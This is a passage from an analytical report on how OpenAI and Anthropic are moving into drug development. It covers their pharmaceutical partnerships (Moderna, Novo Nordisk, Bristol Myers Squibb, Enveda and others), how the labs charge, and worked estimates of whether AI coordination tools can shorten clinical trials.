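That judgment needs some revision after the Mithril purchase. Anthropic now owns two programs that it plans to prepare for human trials, which goes beyond drug discovery. This preparation will require toxicology studies, a manufacturer and an IND, and Anthropic will have to coordinate them. It has not committed to running the trials.

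Anthropic also told Reuters that it is not competing with drug companies. Deutscher infers that it may license its discoveries to them. Such deals are common, since large companies get most of their new drugs from outside, but a treatment for a disease that drug makers have passed over may be hard to license. If no company licensed it, Anthropic would have to pay for the trials itself, find a charity or public funder, or stop development.

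It is also unclear what the former Coefficient team has contributed. Anthropic didn't credit them in its announcements of Claude Science and the binder experiment, and Buntz covers both the Coefficient purchase and the Claude Science launch without linking the team to the product. The team is most likely to have worked on the binder experiment, given Frey's and Stanton's backgrounds. Coefficient's planning tools would bring Anthropic closest to Orchestra's work, but Anthropic announced no similar tools for Claude Science.

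## What Moderna, Novo Nordisk and other drug companies have agreed to

Drug companies have worked with OpenAI since at least 2023 and with Anthropic since at least 2024, mostly on research, documents and general office work. No published agreement shows Moderna or Novo Nordisk using Orchestra's software or letting either lab manage a drug program. In the report on the Orchestra purchase, Mills names both as OpenAI partners but not as Orchestra customers.

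Most public information about these agreements comes from press releases and customer stories, which leave out the price and many of the terms. A company may therefore have agreed to more than it has announced.

### Moderna

Moderna, which makes one of the main COVID-19 vaccines, began working with OpenAI in early 2023. It built an internal chatbot, mChat, on OpenAI's technology, and more than 80% of employees adopted it, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the development of life-saving treatments*. Moderna then tested mChat against Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for large organizations, and chose ChatGPT Enterprise because employees liked it best by far.

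Within two months, Moderna had 750 GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs. Each user averaged 120 conversations a week. Employees used the software a lot, but these figures don't show whether any drug reached patients sooner.

Many of the GPTs had little to do with science. One summarizes contracts, another answers questions about company policies, and a third helps prepare slides for earnings calls. The contract tool could help a program manager who needs to know what a supplier has promised. But someone has to think to ask it, and OpenAI doesn't describe any link between the contracts and the dates of a trial.

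The GPT most relevant to drug development is a pilot called Dose ID. Before a late-stage vaccine trial, a study team has to choose a dose that works well without causing too many side effects. Dose ID is used to verify the dose after the team has picked it. It analyzes the clinical data, applies standard criteria for choosing a dose, and produces charts and a rationale with sources. Meklit Workneh, a director of clinical development at Moderna, said it had provided "supportive rationale" for the team's choice. A stricter test would withhold the team's choice and check whether the model picked the same dose.

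In April 2026, Moderna became one of the first customers for GPT-Rosalind. Its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the model was already helping to turn complex data into experimental workflows (Machine Herald, 2026, citing Euronews). He described faster research only as a potential benefit and gave no figures.

Moderna would be an obvious customer for coordination software. Bancel has said the company might need 100,000 people if it worked in the old way, and he wants it to manage with a few thousand, which it could hardly do with research tools alone.

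### Novo Nordisk's agreements with both labs

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, announced its partnership with OpenAI on April 14, 2026. It covers everything from drug discovery to commercial operations, including training for a workforce of about 68,800. Novo Nordisk (2026) said pilots would start in research and development, manufacturing and commercial operations, with "full integration by the end of 2026". The company didn't define full integration, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it met the deadline.

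The agreement also covers efficiency in manufacturing, supply chain and distribution, which is different from coordinating a drug program. A supply-chain tool might forecast how much Ozempic each country will need next month, while a program manager needs to know whether one batch of an experimental drug will arrive in time for the first patient.

Machine Herald lists Novo as a partner in the launch of GPT-Rosalind two days later, but OpenAI did not name Novo in its April announcement. In June, OpenAI announced Novo's use of the model to analyze datasets, find patterns and test hypotheses. Even then, Mishal Patel, who leads AI and digital innovation in Novo's research and development, spoke only of the "opportunity to explore" what GPT-Rosalind could do for drug discovery.

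On September 16, Novo announced a second agreement, with Anthropic. The companies will work together on discovery problems that Novo's scientists and computational teams have identified. They will start by testing Claude Science in selected research and development workflows, according to Novo Nordisk's *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude* (2026). Novo will also use Anthropic's models to write software.

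Novo has not disclosed the financial terms of its deals with OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs*, 2026) or Anthropic (Jensen, *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*, 2026). Novo is in a hurry, likely because it was first to market with the current generation of obesity drugs but has lost market share to Eli Lilly (Bloomberg, 2026).

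Besides its work with both labs, Novo Nordisk has a research deal with Nvidia, and it analyzes clinical data with an agent on Microsoft's cloud, according to Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk*.

### Ten-minute trial reports

Novo's most specific results come from an older project, NovoScribe, a system it built around Claude to draft clinical study reports. These reports summarize a trial's results for regulators and can run to 300 pages. Novo had earlier tried ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, but correcting their errors sometimes took longer than rewriting the text from scratch. In 2024 it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found far fewer errors, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI has gained recognition from pharmaceutical giants!* (2025).

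NovoScribe limits errors by giving Claude expert-approved text along with the details of the trial. For example, once an expert has approved a definition of obesity, Claude reuses it in later reports on obesity trials. Claude therefore writes less from scratch, and reviewers have less to check.

Accounts of the time saved agree that the work now takes 10 minutes, but differ on how long it took before. Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* gives more than 10 weeks. *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*, by the database company MongoDB, another supplier to the project, gives 12 weeks, and Wallstreetcn gives about 15. None of them explains how Novo measured the times.

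The ten minutes is probably how long the software takes to produce a draft. Waheed Jowiya, who works on Novo's digitalization strategy, told Anthropic that Claude had cut writing time by 90%. Taking 90% off 12 weeks leaves six working days, so people still seem to spend about a week writing each report.

Wallstreetcn reports that Novo Nordisk once needed more than 50 writers for these reports and now needs three. Each writer used to finish an average of 2.3 reports a year, so 50 writers would have produced about 115. If the number of reports stayed the same, each of the three would finish about 38 a year, or one every seven working days. Novo said at the time that it did not plan to cut its writing staff, but would hire fewer writers.

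People also have to review the draft, and Anthropic says review cycles have halved. If a report used to take 12 weeks to write and eight to review, with the new system it would take a little over a week to write and four weeks to review, reducing the total from 20 weeks to about five.

Novo and its suppliers estimate that launching a drug one day earlier is worth up to $15 million. That would require sales of about $5.5 billion a year, which few drugs reach. For a drug with sales of $500 million a year, a day is worth about $1.4 million. Finishing the report sooner brings in this money only if the report would otherwise delay the launch.

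None of these accounts includes an error rate. Anthropic mentions positive feedback from regulators, but a count of the regulators' questions and corrections before and after NovoScribe would be more useful. Much faster drafting is still plausible, because study reports follow a fixed structure and repeat a lot of standard text. Novo also uses the system for patient guides and medical device testing protocols, and says the protocols now need 95% fewer resources.

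Drafting a report is closest to carrying out an analysis, since the software turns trial data into a document that an expert can check against the data. Novo hopes to automate the whole regulatory submission next, which would combine documents from many departments. Assembling those documents is a different task from noticing months ahead that one of them will be late.

### Bristol Myers Squibb and trial planning

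Of the large drug companies, Bristol Myers Squibb (BMS) has come closest to using an AI lab's model for program decisions. On May 20, 2026, it agreed to deploy Claude to more than 30,000 employees in research, clinical development, manufacturing, commercial and corporate roles, according to its release (Bristol Myers Squibb, 2026). In the release, Anthropic's Kauderer-Abrams said that Claude, connected to thousands of the company's data sources, could generate a study report or trace the cause of a manufacturing problem. BMS already had an internal platform with models from more than one developer, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Bristol Myers Squibb, Anthropic Sign AI Platform Agreement*.

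By October, BMS was also using Claude to analyze plans for early trials and estimate their chances of success, according to 龙's summary of Anthropic's announcement for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Michael Pourdehnad, a senior vice president for early clinical development, said a single prompt had produced a full first analysis comparing development options, which normally takes people days.

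This resembles the planning work that Coefficient's platform was reportedly meant to do. Claude helps BMS compare paths, but BMS has not announced an agent that will follow the chosen plan and warn managers when a study falls behind. Claude has access to many internal data sources, so it may already have much of the information such an agent would need.

BMS can check Claude's reasoning now, but checking the success estimates will take much longer. If Claude gives a drug a 30% chance of success and the drug fails, the estimate may still have been right. BMS would need the results of dozens of trials to find out whether drugs with a 30% estimate succeed about 30% of the time. The companies plan to expand the work in 2027 and study whether AI can improve success rates in early development.

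### Anthropic's smaller research partners

BMS is one of six organizations in what Anthropic calls deep research partnerships. Three of the others reported laboratory results, which 龙 describes.

| Partner | What Claude helped with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigning genetic instructions for immune cells that attack tumors | One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version and led cells to make about 10 times as many receptors |
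| Divergence Labs | Designing antibodies for food allergies | About 35,000 designs in a month. In early screening, 20 removed the allergy antibody IgE from immune cells, three of them better than the standard drug |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improving candidate molecules | About 1,010 variants tested in 10 weeks. Binding improved more than tenfold in the best one |

These results all concern drug discovery. At BigHat, Claude proposed variants and, partway through the work, also reanalyzed the raw data with the researchers, and they changed how they were measuring success.

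Enveda's use of Claude is closer to drug development. The company's manufacturing chemists were spending up to 75% of their time on documents, so it built a system that uses Claude to check manufacturing records and flag possible problems. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven they had missed. Reviewers' time fell by 89%, from more than 25 hours to less than three.

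This is better evidence than Novo's because Enveda compared Claude with people on the same documents, but 11 problems is a small sample. A system that misses one in five would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). It would also help to know how many false alarms the reviewers had to dismiss, though dismissing them can't have taken too long if the whole review took under three hours.

Claude also drafted two regulatory documents for Enveda, one in four hours instead of the usual three months or so. Like Novo's ten-minute figure, the four hours may not include the time people spent checking the draft.

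The last partner, the investment firm The Column Group, is setting up a company called Pleiades, where a small team would run more drug programs and more complex ones. Its first tool uses Claude to judge whether a target is worth pursuing, and Pleiades has tried it on 45 target-disease pairs. Judging targets is still a research question, but a small team with many programs would also need the kind of help with contractors that Tranbarger got from Claude at Mithril.

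### Sanofi, Amgen and other clients

The French drug maker Sanofi has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI and Formation Bio, a biotech company focused on AI, to build tools for drug research and development, according to IntuitionLabs' *Novo Nordisk OpenAI Partnership*. *Anthropic launches Claude for Life Sciences with new AI tools* lists Sanofi as an early partner.

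Amgen followed much the same path as Moderna. It was an early ChatGPT Enterprise customer, as BioSpace's *Moderna Among Companies Partnering With OpenAI to Boost AI Efforts* reports, and later one of the first companies to use GPT-Rosalind. Thermo Fisher Scientific was also an early GPT-Rosalind user. Besides selling laboratory equipment, it runs trials and makes drugs for other companies, so it holds many of the records that coordination software needs. OpenAI describes Thermo Fisher's use of GPT-Rosalind only as part of research and discovery.

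AstraZeneca uses a Claude-based tool from the consulting firm Deloitte to draft clinical study protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. Deloitte says the tool allows faster first drafts and shorter reviews. Genentech has brought Claude into its laboratory workflows. Its head of research, Aviv Regev, says in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* that the aim is closed-loop discovery, in which the results of each experiment feed into the design of the next.

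The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organization, is an early GPT-Rosalind customer that also uses Claude. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Claude's agents are meant to ease bottlenecks in "analysis, annotation, and coordination". "Coordination" here means coordinating research projects, and the institute does not take drugs through trials.

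The table sorts the main agreements by the three kinds of AI help described in section one. Drafting documents counts as analysis.

| Client | Lab | Start | Main uses | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | OpenAI | Early 2023, GPT-Rosalind in 2026 | Office work, dose checks, research | Answering, analysis |
| Novo Nordisk | OpenAI | April 2026 | Research, manufacturing, commercial work | Answering, analysis |
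| Novo Nordisk | Anthropic | 2024, wider deal in September 2026 | Trial reports, drug discovery, software | Answering, analysis |
| Sanofi | OpenAI, with Formation Bio | May 2024 | Tools for research and development | Unclear |
| Sanofi | Anthropic | By October 2025 | Claude for Life Sciences | Unclear |
| Amgen | OpenAI | ChatGPT first, GPT-Rosalind in 2026 | Office work, research | Answering, analysis |
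| Thermo Fisher | OpenAI | By April 2026 | Research | Answering, analysis |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Anthropic | May 2026 | Company-wide use, trial planning | Answering, analysis, some planning |
| Enveda | Anthropic | By October 2026 | Manufacturing and regulatory documents | Analysis |
| AstraZeneca | Anthropic, through Deloitte | Not given | Trial protocols | Analysis |

None of the announcements mentions exclusivity, and several clients clearly use more than one supplier. This is easy in research, where a scientist can put the same question to GPT-Rosalind and Claude and compare the answers. But a drug program needs a single shared plan, and two agents updating it could easily make conflicting changes. A company would probably choose one AI lab for coordination and find it hard to switch later, which may be part of why the work appeals to OpenAI.

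### How the labs make money

The simplest way for AI labs to charge is a fee for each employee who has access. This suits company-wide services such as Moderna's ChatGPT. Labs can also charge by use, as OpenAI does for GPT-Rosalind. Large clients usually negotiate a contract that combines access, usage and support. The drug companies here have not published those prices.

Some of the money drug companies spend on AI models goes to firms other than the developers. NovoScribe uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. OpenAI's advisory partners for life sciences include McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain, which help clients decide what to use the model for and set it up.

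The drawback of these arrangements for a lab is that the drug company can keep nearly all of the benefit, as Novo did. Claude had taken over much of the drafting that once occupied more than 50 writers, yet Novo's yearly spending on Claude was less than one writer's salary, according to Wallstreetcn.

A lab would earn more if its fee depended on the value of the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of taking royalties on drugs discovered with its models, but said no such deal existed. None of the agreements described here, including those announced since, mentions royalties.

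A lab might want royalties, but they would not help it soon. Suppose a lab receives 1% of the sales of a drug that is about to enter human trials. The drug has a one in ten chance of approval and, if approved, will sell $1 billion a year for ten years, starting ten years from now. The lab would then receive $10 million a year, or $100 million in total. Given the chance of failure, the expected total is $10 million. Discounted at 10% a year, that is worth about $2.4 million today.

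That would still be far more than Novo spends on Claude each year, and a lab with royalties on a hundred such drugs could expect $1 billion in total. But the lab would wait more than a decade for most of the money, and its shareholders look at results every quarter.

Royalties would also cause arguments about credit. If Novo found a target with GPT-Rosalind, designed the molecule with Claude Science and chose the dose with its Microsoft agent, each supplier could claim to have contributed. A drug company can avoid the problem by paying for usage and keeping the rights. A supplier of coordination software would have an even weaker claim to a royalty, because the software doesn't invent anything. A bonus for meeting a filing date might suit that supplier better, though it and the drug company would have to agree on when the filing would have happened without the software.

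Anthropic could also profit from the programs it acquired with Mithril, but it would bear the cost of any that failed. Under a royalty agreement, the drug company bears that cost.

### Growth beyond coding

Investors want to know how far the labs can expand beyond coding. The question became more pressing for Anthropic after its public offering in November, since it now has to show that it can sustain growth and make a profit, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. Anthropic featured biology prominently in its prospectus. The prospectus listed the discovery of cures first among AI's benefits, according to *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026).

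Selling seats alone would not add much to Anthropic's revenue. If BMS paid an illustrative $50 a month for each of 30,000 employees, Anthropic would receive $18 million a year. It would need nearly 780 clients of that size to match its annualized revenue of $14 billion in February, and there are far fewer drug companies with 30,000 employees.

Agents could bring in more revenue because they work for longer and use more tokens. According to MedCity News, Jandali, Anthropic's head of life-sciences sales, has compared drug research to software development, where AI went from completing lines of code to writing programs largely on its own. An agent that monitors a drug program every day would produce steady revenue for years, while a scientist may stop asking questions once a project ends.

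The comparison with coding is imperfect because a programmer can find out within minutes whether new code works, while a drug company may wait years to learn whether a model chose a good target. By then, several newer models will have replaced that model. This delay makes it hard to prove that one lab's product is worth more than another's.

Companies can find out sooner whether AI helps with documents and schedules than whether it helps design drugs. Enveda, for example, could count the hours its reviewers saved as soon as the test was over. Ellis-Taitt says large drug companies can act on these early gains without waiting for trial results. If so, the AI labs may earn money from paperwork and coordination well before any drug their models designed reaches the market. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova predicts that one of the labs will buy a pharmaceutical company in 2027.

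### Competitors

Several companies that supply or work with the labs also compete with them. Amazon provides Claude to Novo through its cloud service, but it also has its own product, Amazon Bio Discovery. Benchling is linked to Claude, but it already stores much of the data it would need to offer its own coordination tools.

Nvidia has a $1 billion collaboration with Eli Lilly, one of 16 AI-related deals that Lilly has signed since 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Lilly also has a $2.75 billion agreement with Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to discover drugs. These sums can't be fairly compared with Novo's much smaller early spending on Claude, because headline figures for such deals can include investments spread over years or payments that depend on a drug's success.

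Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, designs drugs with its own AI models. According to Ellis-Taitt's publication, Capsul News, it had raised a record $5 billion by late November 2026 and signed a research deal with Merck two days later. It competes more with Anthropic's protein design than with Orchestra. Ellis-Taitt thinks smaller specialists have only a short time to show that they have something the big labs can't build or buy.

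### What the share prices can show

Shares in four established companies (Recursion, Schrödinger, IQVIA and Charles River) reportedly fell after OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April. Recursion and Schrödinger use or sell software for drug discovery, so investors had some reason to see the model as a competitor. The other two are contract research organizations, and Charles River is known mainly for animal studies.

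A one-day fall in a company's share price is weak evidence that it will lose business. GPT-Rosalind was only a research preview at the time (Tolomia, 2026), so investors were reacting to what they expected the model to do.

The effect of the wider market also has to be subtracted from the figure. Suppose a stock usually moves one and a half times as much as the market, and it falls 5% on a day when the market falls 1%. The market accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the drop, which leaves 3.5. If the stock often moves by 4% on an ordinary day, those 3.5 points could easily have another cause. When several related stocks fall together, chance is less likely to be the reason, but they may all be reacting to the same news about interest rates or research budgets.

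The effect on contract organizations is also uncertain. GPT-Rosalind can't dose animals or examine patients. Charles River may sell fewer animal studies if the model helps drug companies drop weak candidates early, or more if it helps them find more candidates worth testing. New orders over the next few years would show which effect was larger.

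## Whether better coordination shortens drug development

None of these agreements comes with data on how much sooner a drug reached patients. The case for software like Orchestra's therefore depends on studies of where drug programs lose time, and on how much of that time better coordination could recover.

### The wait between trials

Drug companies call the time between two phases of trials white space. Many had measured it but kept the results private, so the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, an academic group in Boston, studied it using drugs approved from 2008 to 2018. *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2021) reports that 82% of programs without an expedited review had a gap between the end of phase 2 and the start of the main phase 3 trials, averaging 17 months. In the other 18%, the phases overlapped. The average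 gap grew from 12 months in 2008–2013 to 21.6 months in 2014–2018.

Executives told Tufts that the gaps had four main causes: slow exchanges with regulators, missing information when a decision was due, failure to plan for later needs such as manufacturing, and trouble reaching agreement inside the company. Orchestra's software could plausibly help with the last three. According to the article, companies could shorten these gaps more easily than the trials because much of the work is administrative and internal.

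Some of the waiting is deliberate, though. Scaling up production of a drug's commercial form can take months or years, and a company could save time by starting before it has the phase 2 results. But only 28% of drugs pass phase 2, so it would usually be paying to scale up a drug that fails. An agent can point out that manufacturing will cause a delay, but executives may already know this and prefer to wait.

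More recent figures cover the gaps between all the trials in a program. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that these gaps added 32 months to a program in 2022 but only 17 months in 2024, about 15% of a 9.3-year program. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the total grew by three months in 2025, which would bring it to about 20 months.

### Contracts and trial sites

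Programs also lose time before each trial, while the sponsor chooses hospitals and clinics and prepares them to enroll patients. In a 2018 Tufts survey, these steps took an average of 31.4 weeks for phase 2 and 3 trials, a month longer than ten years earlier. CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD* (2018) reports that respondents attributed 61% of that time, or about 19 weeks, to activities such as negotiating contracts and budgets.

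The journal version of the survey, *Assessing Study Start-up Practices, Performance, and Perceptions*, found that CROs finished the work on trial sites 6 to 11 weeks faster than sponsors. Unless sponsors keep the harder trials for themselves, this suggests that experience and organization can save a month or two per trial.

Some of the delay is outside the sponsor's control. Another Tufts study, covering 5,296 sites in 105 trials, found that academic centers and hospitals took 12.9 months from the first visit to the first patient, compared with 7.9 months at community practices. The largest bottleneck is the contract, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Hospitals took 4.1 months to sign it and community practices took 1.1, which accounts for three months of the five-month difference. An agent working for the sponsor could notice that a hospital's lawyers had held a contract for six weeks,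 but it couldn't make them sign.

Contract delays remain common. ICON, a large CRO, surveyed more than 100 investigators and senior site staff in June 2025. Of these, 66% said they often had contract and budget delays, and 55% said a site took more than five months to open after the sponsor selected it (Applied Clinical Trials, 2025).

Earlier software did not solve the problem. Mary Jo Lamberti, who led the 2018 survey, said companies had adopted new technology but the process remained "highly inefficient". Tufts CSDD's *First Comprehensive Clinical Site Initiation Benchmark* (2018) reports that one site in ten never opened. Orchestra's agents can read messages and reports, which the older tools mostly could not, but the companies that sold those tools also promised faster trials.

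### What a day of delay costs

For decades, the industry said that each day of delay cost $4 million to $5 million in lost sales, a figure from 1993 estimates based on the best-selling drugs of the time. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) puts the average at about $800,000, based on sales of 645 drugs launched since 2000. *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* (2024), by the same researchers, put it at about $500,000, also from 645 drugs. The reason for the difference is unclear. Both figures are far below the $15 million that Novo Nordisk and its suppliers give as the maximum for a successful drug.

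Running a phase 2 or 3 trial costs about $40,000 a day on average. Smith and colleagues estimate the daily cost at $55,716 for phase 3, $23,737 for phase 2 and $7,829 for phase 1. They divided each trial's whole budget by its length, so these averages probably overstate the cost of a day spent waiting for a contract, when the company isn't yet paying to treat anyone.

Because most drugs fail, a saved day is also worth more late in development than early. Suppose better coordination shortens the gap before phase 3 by 60 days. Given the pass rates in section one, a drug at that point has about a 50% chance of approval. At $500,000 to $800,000 in sales a day, the expected gain is $15 million to $24 million. Before phase 1, when the chance of approval is 6.7%, the same 60 days are worth only $2 million to $3.2 million. These figures are sales rather than profits, and the money arrives years later,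 but a large company could still justify paying for software that saved a few weeks late in a program.

Saving time has a smaller effect on how many drugs reach the market. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2025) estimated that making FDA's review nine months longer would raise development costs and, by the second decade, reduce approvals by about one new drug a year, or 2%. If the effect is about the same size in reverse, saving nine months would add roughly one drug a year across the industry. Patients would also get all the other new drugs nine months earlier, which could matter more to them than the additional drug.

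### Where the 20% claim comes from

OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (April 2026) claims that much more time could be saved. It cites "one analysis" estimating that AI tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20% by improving trial design, finding eligible patients, monitoring safety and predicting which parts of a trial will fail. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* repeated the figure but noted that the report was a policy pitch.

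OpenAI does not name the analysis. The likely source is *Faster, smarter trials*, an article by the consulting firm McKinsey, because it is the first link on that page. But the article never gives a figure of "more than 20%" for the clinical phase. It estimates that modern software could make trial start-up 15% to 20% faster, and that using AI and patient data to choose better end points could "potentially" shorten trials by 15% to 30%. OpenAI may have taken a number from the middle of the second range.

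An end point is the result by which a trial judges a drug. A cancer trial might measure how long patients live or how soon their tumors start growing again. Tumor growth can usually be measured sooner, so using it can save a year or more, but the regulator has to accept that it predicts a real benefit. Choosing an end point is a scientific and regulatory decision, so little of the 15% to 30% would come from coordination.

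McKinsey also assumes that the drug company has already modernized its trial software and connected its data. In the article, McKinsey doesn't say how many trials it studied or how it calculated the estimates. It says that 40% to 50% of the 20 largest drug companies have invested heavily in modernizing, but that many of them have yet to see a clear return.

The start-up estimate is closer to what Orchestra does, but the time saved is a small part of a whole program. Cutting 20% from 31.4 weeks would save about six weeks per trial. A program with one phase 2 trial followed by one phase 3 trial would save about 13 weeks, or 2.4% of the ten-year median for clinical development.

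Better coordination alone is unlikely to shorten drug development by 20%. That would take two years off a ten-year program, but the gaps between trials total only about 20 months, so software that eliminated all of them would shorten the program by about 17%. A more realistic target might be to save a quarter of the gap time plus the 13 weeks of start-up time. If the two don't overlap, the saving would be about eight months, or nearly 7%.

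### Patients, follow-up and failure

The opposing case is that patients and biology account for most of a program's length, and coordination can shorten only the rest. Suppose a phase 3 trial needs 600 patients, the sites enroll 40 a month, and doctors must follow each patient for two years. Enrollment takes 15 months and the last patient finishes 24 months later, so the trial takes 39 months even if nobody misses a deadline. Doubling the enrollment rate would save seven and a half months, but only a different end point would shorten the two years of follow-up.

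Enrollment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and IQVIA's 2026 report calls it the most important opportunity to speed up trials. Cancer trials generally take 30% to 40% longer than others. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a January 2026 review, attributes this to complex designs, longer screening and longer treatment. A better project plan does not simplify the designs or shorten screening or treatment.

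Trials also often run late. McKinsey's *Accelerating clinical trials to improve biopharma R&D productivity* cites an estimate that up to 80% fail to finish on time, and finds that the average phase 3 trial lengthened from 41 months in 2011–2015 to 44 months in 2016–2021. Poor coordination could be one cause, but trials can also run late because a company overestimated how many patients it could enroll. If it expects to find 40 patients a month and only 25 are eligible and willing, the trial will be late however well the company manages it.

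The more serious objection is that most of the time and money goes into drugs that fail. According to *Clinical Trials in Alzheimer's Disease*, companies abandon 80% of the drugs they test after phase 1 or 2 because the drugs are too toxic or don't work well enough. Better coordination would reveal these failures sooner but would not prevent them. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* identifies success rates, especially in phases 2 and 3, as the biggest influence on efficiency. Raising phase 2 success from the median to the level of the top quarter of companies saves $383 million per approved drug. By comparison, reaching the market 60 days sooner adds $30 million to $48 million in sales per drug, based on the Tufts figures.

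This is a convincing argument against promises of much faster development, but a weaker one against buying the software, since saving eight months on a successful drug would still be valuable. Coordination can also help with enrollment indirectly, because a site that opens two months earlier can start looking for patients sooner.

Investors have argued the opposite, that development holds back new medicines more than discovery does. In *Investing in Formation Bio*, Kupor (2024) says, without giving figures, that Formation Bio runs trials much faster than the industry norm. Kupor's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in both Formation Bio and Orchestra.

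### The record of AI-designed drugs

If failure is the main problem, AI might help more by designing better molecules. By late 2023, AI-focused biotech companies and their partners had brought 75 molecules into human trials, according to OpenAI. In April 2026, Axios reported that no fully AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had made it through phase 3. Which drugs count as "fully" AI-designed is debatable, since chemists use software in designing many drugs.

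The most encouraging recent results are from phase 1. In *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) compares AI-enabled programs at small companies with other programs at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programs passed phase 1, a substantially higher share than among the others. They did about as well as the others in phase 2, and too few had reached the end of phase 3 to compare.

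The phase 2 result matters because a company could raise its phase 1 success rate by advancing safe but ineffective molecules. More of its molecules would then fail in phase 2, and Roland found no sign of that. If an average program's phase 1 success rate rose from 47.3% to 75% and its later rates stayed the same, its overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. This comparison is rough because the two phase 1 rates come from different databases.

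The sample is also small. If 30 of 40 programs had passed, for example, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Most of the programs used AI to design a molecule for a target scientists already knew, so the results provide little evidence on whether AI can find good new targets.

None of this is evidence that coordination software shortens drug development. Most of these companies used AI to find or design the drug, which is closer to what GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science do. Roland found no improvement in overall speed, and industry-wide success rates did not change from the year before.

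### Speed against success

The number of new drugs a company produces depends on how long its candidates spend in trials and how many succeed. Suppose a company has room for 70 candidates in trials, each occupies a place for seven years, and 10% win approval. The company can then start ten candidates a year, and one a year is approved.

If better coordination cuts the time by 20%, each candidate occupies its place for 5.6 years. The company can then start 12.5 candidates a year and win 1.25 approvals a year, if places are the limiting factor. If its budget covers only ten new candidates a year, and a faster trial costs as much as a slow one, it still gets one approval a year. Raising the success rate to 15% gives 1.5 approvals a year at the original speed, even with the fixed budget.

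| Illustrative case | Starts per year | Success rate | Approvals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 20% faster, places are the limit | 12.5 | 10% | 1.25 |
| 20% faster, budget is the limit | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Original speed, better candidates | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Failures end two years sooner, places are the limit | 13.5 | 10% | 1.35 |

To produce as many drugs through speed alone as it would with better candidates, the company would have to cut development time by a third, even with unlimited money. But even if speed produced no extra drugs, each approved drug would arrive 1.4 years earlier, which is worth $256 million to $409 million in sales based on the Tufts figures.

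The last row is the most favorable to coordination. The successful drug still takes seven years, but the company drops the nine failures after five, so the average time falls to 5.2 years. That is a larger gain than making every trial 20% faster. The company also saves what it would have spent on the last two years of each failure, so part of the gain remains when the budget is the limit.

Software could help by informing executives of disappointing results sooner, but they have to be willing to stop developing the drug. A small company with a single drug may continue after a disappointing result because stopping would mean closing down, and getting the result sooner wouldn't change that.

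### Agents on long jobs

There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that agents can do this kind of work over months. In October 2025, Clinical Leader (2025) reported one expert's view that AI in clinical development had reached the stage of "small proofs of concept" and that the problem was now how to scale them up.

PharmaSource's *AI Drug Development* reports a more ambitious forecast from McKinsey that agents could raise productivity in clinical development by 35% to 45% and halve the time needed to design a trial. The headline describes this as a 50% cut in trial timelines, a much larger claim, because designing a trial takes far less time than running one. Productivity gains also shorten a program only if they save time on its critical path.

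OpenAI gives one example close to Orchestra's work. Junevity, a biotech company with roughly fifteen people, uses AI to help its clinical, toxicology and regulatory staff coordinate without passing every question to another specialist. A co-founder says the company has moved toward human trials at a fraction of the usual cost. Like Mithril, Junevity is a small company describing its own work, and there is no similar company to compare it with.

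Small errors add up within a single job, as they do over a year of plan updates. If handling a late batch takes five steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole job right only 77% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. If a person catches half the errors at each step, the rate rises to 88%, but that person has to check every step.

Scientists already spend a lot of time checking and revising AI output. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. People also ask for changes to good work, so this share is not an error rate. But Orchestra's agents start work without a request, so a company would have to decide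 who follows up. Early users of Claude Science praised many of its features but said its reasoning needed work, according to Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, offers broader evidence. The researchers surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research.

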